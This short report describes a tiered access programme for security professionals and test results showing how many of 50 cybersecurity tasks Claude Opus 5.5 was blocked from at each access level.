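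In October Anthropic opened a wider programme for security professionals, with three levels of access. In a test of Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 cybersecurity tasks, the ordinary safeguards blocked all 50. The lowest level of verified access still blocked 46. The next level blocked none, and the model completed 34, as many as it did without safeguards. A security firm approved for that level can get nearly all the help it would want from the model, but Anthropic can still end its access.
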